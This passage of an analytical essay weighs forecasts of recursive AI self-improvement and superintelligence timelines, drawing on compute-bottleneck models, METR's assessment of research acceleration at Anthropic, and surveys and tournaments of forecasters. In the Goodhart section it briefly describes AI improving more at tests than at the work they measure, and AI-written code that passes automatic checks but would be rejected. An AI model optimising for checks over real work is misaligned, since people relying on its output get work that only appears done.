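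AI research could shorten the step a great deal without exploding. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of human-only progress every year. At that pace, the 118 years of human-only progress in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast would take about 12 years.

Ord also objects that most of these models aren't about intelligence. If *A* is efficiency, its growth makes AI cheaper to run and more numerous, and he suggests calling the result a "labour explosion". He considers this something of a lower limit on what might happen, because AI could also work on making itself smarter. Economists prefer to model efficiency because it is easier to measure than intelligence.

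This affects what we can learn from the models about physical technology. If Amodei is right that large numbers of experts are enough, a labour explosion would supply them. But more copies may never be enough if the work requires ability far above that of the best experts. Chan and colleagues treat a gain in capability as equivalent to a proportional increase in the number of researchers, but they call this assumption questionable and note that perhaps no number of mediocre researchers could replace one genius.

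### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers learn what works by training models, and a larger AI workforce on the same computers has less computing power per researcher. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the outcome depends on how easily thinking can replace this computing power. With hardware held fixed, there are three cases:

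- If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, an explosion requires *r* to be above 1, as in the standard model.
- If it is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's share of research spending must be above 1.
- If it is below 1, an explosion can happen only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

In the middle case, computing power takes about two-thirds of research spending and labour takes a third, according to one estimate that Tadepalli cites. The value of *r* would then have to be above 3, and none of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates is that high.

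Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, so they looked at how much more of it the companies used per employee. Their estimate was 2.58, which means that thinking and computing power replace each other easily. Because experiments may have to grow along with the largest models, they also made an estimate that counted experiments near the size of the largest training runs instead of raw computing power. That estimate was −0.10, effectively zero, which would mean that extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments.

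Neither result deserves much weight. The data contain only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training. The number of large experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, when they calculated computing prices another way.

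Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives several replies to the objection, though it appeared before Whitfill and Wu's paper. The most persuasive draws on the past decade, when training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of computing power for AI, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run fell considerably. If such experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This reply isn't conclusive, because companies' total computing power was growing throughout that period, and it wouldn't be growing in the scenario at issue.

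Forethought also argues that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and that researchers can learn from small experiments, stop unpromising ones early or pursue approaches that need few experiments. Only one of these routes has to work. Forethought adds that economists' low estimates of the elasticity come mostly from industries such as manufacturing, where the ratio of labour to equipment varied only about twofold and the workers didn't become smarter.

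Even a hard limit on the speed of software progress might allow a lot of acceleration. If thinking and computing power have equal weight, unlimited thinking could make software progress about 6 times as fast as today with an elasticity of 0.7, and about 32 times as fast with an elasticity of 0.83. Forethought considers a limit below 10 times today's pace implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, because a vast number of superintelligent researchers could find many ways to make better use of the same computers. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 118 years of human-only progress would take about 20 years at a constant 6 times today's pace, and less than four years at 32 times. Their multiplier of 2,000 for an ASI would need an elasticity above about 0.92.

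Forethought tentatively estimated a 10 to 40% chance that effective computing power for training could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Experiments that randomly assigned research teams different computing budgets would be much better evidence than anything now available, and Whitfill and Wu say they plan such trials.

### Skills that need practice in the real world

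Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that even if AI research accelerates without limit, the result won't be superintelligence in most other fields. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. He expects AI confined to a data centre to improve itself against tests, and to improve more at the tests than at the work they are meant to measure.

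Reed argues that AI has become good at what it can practise, which he thinks explains why its abilities are so uneven. Companies still build many training exercises one at a time, each to fix a particular failure. Programming is unusual because the internet contains the work itself, as code. For most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice, and he compares training on these to learning chess from commentary instead of from games.

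Reed considers three ways around this and rejects them. The first is learning from fewer examples, which doesn't help if no relevant examples exist. The second is simulated practice, but someone has to know whether the simulation is accurate, and an AI that doesn't yet understand a job can't judge that. Some information, such as which product customers will choose, also doesn't exist until people act. The third is for AI to learn on the job once it leaves the data centre, but Reed doubts that it could develop a good method for this without a varied set of real problems to test the method on.

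Reed cites a finding that maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the AI-written changes that pass an automatic test. If the gap between passing a test and producing acceptable work is that large in programming, the field with the best data, it may be larger elsewhere.

The argument is convincing for politics, negotiation and business, where other people's reactions decide what works. It is weaker for chemistry or engineering, where the laws are known and laboratories can supply the missing feedback, as one did for OpenAI's protein designs. Companies also sell their AI to customers, whose work could give it practice if the customers agree to share the data.

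Reed claims only that superintelligence will require slow and expensive use of AI throughout the economy, not that it is impossible. Chan and colleagues partly agree, since they expect fields such as biology to depend more on slow and costly feedback than AI research does. If so, a very fast acceleration of AI research might shorten the step by years for software and mathematics but by much less for medicine.

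### What the companies have measured

AI already does much of the work at the leading companies. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development there that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic got such figures by sorting the work into 378 categories, weighting each by the time staff spend on it and rating how far AI had automated it.

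Automation matters here only if it makes AI improve faster. From 12 August to 29 October, METR investigated this for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* by interviewing staff and examining the company's data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main conclusion, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

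The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considered that number very uncertain.

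A doubling of overall progress implies a larger speed-up in software, because computing power also contributes to the scores. Tadepalli cites an estimate that software accounted for slightly more than half of past growth in a similar index. If the total pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, entirely through software, then AI has made software progress about 2.5 times as fast. This rough figure is half the multiplier of 5 that Kokotajlo and Lifland expected from a superhuman coder.

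The result depends partly on models that the public can't use. TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that an earlier estimate, which excluded the newest internal models, was about 1.7 times. METR warned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It also warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment.

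Employees reported much larger effects. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and faster individuals don't necessarily make a faster company. It had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, wording and coarse questions, and noted that people are bad at answering such questions accurately.

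Anthropic broadly accepted the November findings. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI is speeding up research "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He defended the removal of evidence, saying it was commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, in a statement reproduced in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

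Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about itself in its October safety report for the Gemini 4 Argon model, which the Russian technology site iXBT describes in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). Based on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, the company found no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole. AI wrote more than 75% of its working code, but people still had to revise about 88% of the changes. That same week, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was starting on a path of recursive self-improvement, with Gemini helping to create the next Gemini.

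Google DeepMind also has an index, built from 92 tests. It rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, 1.3 times as fast as the 0.091 points a month before. The difference was not statistically significant, but Google DeepMind had only about six months of data, and a speed-up of 1.3 times is also the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. The result is therefore consistent with either no acceleration or a moderate one. The company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more investment and computing power, not to help from AI.

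| Company | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pace of improvement in test scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times as fast (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic | Employees' estimates of their own productivity | About 12 times higher |
| Anthropic | Research and development AI does with only high-level supervision | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August |
| Google DeepMind | Pace of improvement in test scores since April 2026 | 1.3 times as fast, not significant |
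| Google DeepMind | Code changes that people delegate entirely to AI | 7.5% in April 2026, 11.9% in September |

The difference may exist because Anthropic has automated more of its research, as the last measure for each company suggests. But the two shares aren't directly comparable, because one weights tasks by staff time and the other counts code changes.

Even the doubling at Anthropic doesn't show that *r* is above 1. Research speeds up whenever AI takes over more of the work, so it would speed up for a while even if *r* were 0.8. The difference would become visible only later, when little work was left to automate and progress either kept accelerating or began to slow. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

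The new data also don't refute Reed's objection. Anthropic could double its pace again on tasks that are easy to check while its models improved much more slowly at developing medicines or running factories.

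## How far off the estimates have been

Many inputs to these forecasts, such as how much research remains and how much AI will help with it, are expert guesses. Nobody can check guesses about superintelligence yet, but people have been forecasting AI for decades, and enough of their predicted dates have passed or been revised to give an idea of how large the errors are.

### Surveys of AI researchers

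Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers in October 2023 and reported it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They wrote to people who had published at any of six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 replied, 15% of those they reached. Half the respondents named the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave its chance of happening within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

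Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and on average they gave this a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, and their average was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. In the 2016 edition, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), respondents put the full automation of occupations 122 years away, 77 years later than that of tasks. In 2022 the gap was 104 years.

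Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. One of their suggestions is that the word "occupations" makes people think of physical work, and the respondents had just considered truck drivers and surgeons. The gap would then partly reflect how much harder they expect physical work to be for AI. But when respondents suggested an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics, ahead of science and healthcare.

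The estimates also depended on how respondents were asked about time. Those who named years put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed periods put it 34 years away.

Respondents also gave a median 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of machines overtaking people at every task, and a 60% chance within 30 years. If the yearly chance stays constant between those points, the chance reaches 50% after about 22 years. Lifland's medians for AI that matches the top experts and for ASI are about nine months apart, roughly a thirtieth of that time. The milestones aren't identical, but that can hardly explain a difference this large.

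In the same part of the survey, the median answers were a 20% chance of explosive improvement in the world's technology within two years and an 80% chance within 30. Both figures are higher than those for vastly superhuman AI, so the typical respondent seems to expect very fast technological progress even if AI isn't far smarter than people. This agrees with Amodei, but it is only opinion, and it seems insensitive to evidence. Three of these four medians were the same in 2016 and 2023, although AI had changed enormously, and the fourth rose only from 50% to 60%.

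### Forecasts that people can now score

In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the results for the 38 questions, out of 172, that have known answers.

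| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the date it did | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 |
| Average chance given to four AI results, including the Olympiad | 9.7% | 24.6% | All four happened |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
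| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

Forecasters underestimated AI and overestimated both physical technologies, in one case by a factor of 32 to 60. Two technologies are a small sample, and money and policy affect carbon capture at least as much as engineering does. Still, one would expect this pattern if people underrate how fast software improves and forget how long it takes to build things.

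Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Their accuracy on these near-term questions was not associated with any particular view of long-term risk, so we can't use it to decide whom to trust about superintelligence.

The institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. If the chance were the same every year, that would be about 6% a year. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, came about a year later.

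In spring 2026, the panel forecast the length of the longest software task that any AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports.

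These experts still expected general AI to be a long way off. They gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AI outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If that happens, their median date is 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. After including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen before 2100, the overall chance reaches 50% only around 2057. The experts also gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture did.

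Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were the most accurate, though they mostly expected slightly faster progress than occurred. Todd suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months.

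*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, mentions a disagreement over when AI would match the top human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver thought it would take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. By July 2026 AI had probably caught up, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. If so, Silver's estimate was too long by at least a factor of ten. The result is still compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at predicting geopolitical events, because AI would also be expected to match people if they are near the limit of how well such events can be predicted. That view will be harder to defend if newer systems do clearly better than people, and the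 institute expects many of them to rank above superforecasters on part of its test.

### Dates calculated from computing power

The oldest quantitative forecasts compare computers with the brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Since 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted 2029, and since 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given a 50% chance by 2028. The AI Futures Project thinks forecasts based on this comparison have a surprisingly good record. That seems fair compared with what most people expected in 2000, but Kurzweil's and Legg's dates haven't arrived yet, and people tend to remember the old predictions that still look plausible.

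Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" made the method more careful. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that she made five guesses at the computation needed to train a human-level AI, based on things like the computing power of the brain, and took a weighted average. She then estimated how quickly effective compute would grow and concluded that it would reach that amount around 2050. That date now looks about 20 years too late, even though her guesses about how much computation AI would need have held up well.

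The forecast went wrong largely because both computing power and software efficiency grew faster than expected. A modest error in a growth rate can move the predicted date by a decade. If AI needs ten more orders of magnitude of effective compute, reaching that level takes 10 years at tenfold growth a year, but 21 years at threefold growth.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model added the effect of AI speeding up its own development. With his original settings, it predicted human-level AI in 2040, according to the AI Futures Project, or 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten. Updating the figures for computing power and software progress, without changing the equations, moves the date about ten years earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

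### One group's revisions in a year

The AI Futures Project has published its revisions in unusual detail, which makes it possible to see why each date moved.

| Update | Change in the forecast | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later | Corrections to the model |
| April 2026 | About 18 months earlier | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | New methods and data |
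| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The largest part of the December 2025 delay, about two of the five years, came from correcting how the old model treated AI's help with research, along with related changes. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would go on improving twice as fast for good, although further improvements actually get harder to find. It also contained a programming error that exaggerated how much AI would help in the years between today's systems and a superhuman coder. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added another year, counting the computing power used for experiments added one more, and revised parameters added the last. The AI Futures Project says the improvements to its model changed its views more than new evidence did.

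In April, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved the forecasts earlier instead of later. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought that time horizons were doubling faster, with Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time falling from five and a half months to about four. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by the model Claude Opus 4.6, and he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of work to one.

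By August, Kokotajlo had three ways of estimating the date, based on time horizons, company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The three methods gave nearly the same answer, which made him somewhat more confident. He and his co-authors acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed their existing views.

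Less than three months later, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. The chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Six months before METR's report, the expert panel's median date for AI that meets a somewhat lower bar was more than 20 years later.

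The new date could be an overreaction. The low end of METR's range for the acceleration was 1.3 times, and if that is correct, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He thinks many people who changed their dates after the report were correcting for months of ignoring what the companies were saying.

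The scenario *AI 2027* has so far mostly predicted faster progress than has occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace, a figure that rose to about 75% by July. In November, however, the same group estimated that AI was already speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later, so the scenario appears to have been too slow on the measure that matters most to its next prediction.

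Lifland's experience also shows how hard it is to correct for unknown errors. In 2025 he forecast a superhuman coder in 2030, later than his model's date of December 2028, to allow for mistakes he hadn't found. By that December he was glad he had. He then added about a year and a half to the new model's date for the same reason, but the next revisions moved his forecast earlier.

### METR's sensitivity test

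The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. METR found that changing just one of them could move the predicted date of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter describes whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last.

A simplified calculation shows why this has such a large effect. In May 2026, the best model had an 80% time horizon of about three hours. Reaching three years of human work, or about 6,000 hours, would take 11 more doublings. In the table, the first doubling takes four months.

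| Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for 11 doublings | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 27 months | August 2028 |
| The same | 44 months | January 2030 |
| 10% longer | 74 months | July 2032 |

It would take several more years of data to tell these patterns apart reliably, and by then the forecast would be much less useful. METR thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the question. It built an eight-parameter model that doesn't use time horizons and got a median of 2032 for automating 99% of AI research. The AI Futures Project accepted much of this criticism, and its August update gives the most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers.

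### Why the errors are so large

Some of the disagreement arises because the quantity has no unit. Survey respondents who answered about tasks and occupations may have imagined different things, and so may two people who both say "vastly better". Even professional forecasters can be unclear about what an estimate measures. According to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the expert panel, had to correct its first report after readers found a mistake in how it had presented one question. The question involved predicting what the panel would later conclude, rather than what would happen.

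There is also no example of a mind above human level in most kinds of work. Someone who estimates that an ASI would need 19 more years of human research, or 95, can't check that against past cases the way an engineer can compare the cost of a bridge with that of other bridges. The forecasters' ranges for the last step run from a couple of years to a million. Chess engines and proof-writing models are the nearest cases, but they work where rules are exact and answers are easy to check.

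People have also been poor at guessing which skills are hard for machines. In 2023, AI researchers expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, prove theorems fit for the best mathematics journals in 22 and solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in 27. AI did the mathematics first, and robots still fail at most household tasks. However, the survey question required AI to work without further human input, and a mathematician took part in proving the Riemann hypothesis.

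Similar errors happen within programming. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a forecaster who expected AI's time horizon to be about four times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. It turned out to be about 20 times longer, and perhaps more than 100. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, it is two or three times shorter than on METR's. The same model's time horizon can therefore differ 40- to 60-fold between kinds of programming, or more than five doublings.

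Experts who share assumptions tend to make the same errors. They read the same papers and use the same few data sets, and in November many of them changed their dates because of one report about one company. Averaging their answers reduces only the errors they don't share. Suppose each of 100 forecasters is typically wrong by a factor of three. If their errors are independent, the geometric average is typically wrong by about 12%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically wrong by a factor of 2.2, and asking another thousand people would hardly improve it.

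### How separate errors combine

An estimate for a physical technology multiplies and divides several uncertain numbers. Suppose people would need 1,000 experiments to develop a new material, each experiment takes a month, a laboratory can run 20 at once, and AI needs only a fifth as many experiments as people do. Ignoring the time spent thinking, the work takes

1,000 × 1 month / (20 × 5) = 10 months

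Now suppose each of the four numbers could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If all four were wrong in the least helpful way, the answer would be off by 3⁴, or 81. Independent errors partly offset each other, so this is unlikely. On a logarithmic scale their squares add up, and the typical combined error is

3^√4 = 3² = 9

The 10 months could then be anything from about one month to seven and a half years. But the four errors probably aren't independent. Someone who is too optimistic about AI may assume too few experiments, too little time for each, too large a laboratory and too much skill in choosing what to test. If the effects of any two errors on the answer have a correlation of *c*, the exponent becomes √(4 + 12*c*).

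| Correlation between errors | Combined error | Range around 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 times | 5 weeks to 7.5 years |
| 0.2 | 16 times | 3 weeks to 13 years |
| 0.5 | 32 times | 9 days to 27 years |
| 1 | 81 times | 4 days to 68 years |

A correlation of 0.5 between the errors in the guesses more than triples the uncertainty. A forecaster can look for this correlation by checking whether all the guesses lean the same way, and by getting each guess from someone who doesn't know what the others are for.

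### Errors about the size of the step and errors about its difficulty

Most of the estimates that have been checked against results concern how hard the required level of AI is to reach. Cotra and Davidson underestimated how quickly the inputs to AI would grow, and models passed particular tests sooner than the tournament's forecasters expected. Almost nobody has checked an estimate of how much smarter than humans AI must be, because that would require an AI that had already caused a very large physical change.

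The closest evidence comes from coding. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one year, which removed about 1.6 doublings, or six months at the current pace. In the same update, he concluded that progress was faster than he had thought, which moved the expected date earlier still.

For physical technology, the errors may partly cancel. If AI reaches expert level ten years sooner than people expect, but the factories and trials take ten years longer, a forecast for the final product could be right by accident. The tournament's results on hydrogen and carbon capture tend to fit this pattern. The errors could also compound, because an AI that has mastered mathematics may still lack the laboratory judgment needed to develop a new drug. The required level would then be higher than people think, and slow experiments would make it harder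 to reach.

Even errors of equal size that push a forecast in opposite directions may not cancel, because an error about how far AI has to go can matter more than one about how much it speeds up research. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's formula, the research needed grows exponentially with the size of the step. Going from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher would take humans alone about 19 years, but a step twice as large would take them about 61. If AI also sped up research by twice as much as expected, those 61 years of work would take only as long as about 30 were expected to, which is still well above the original 19.
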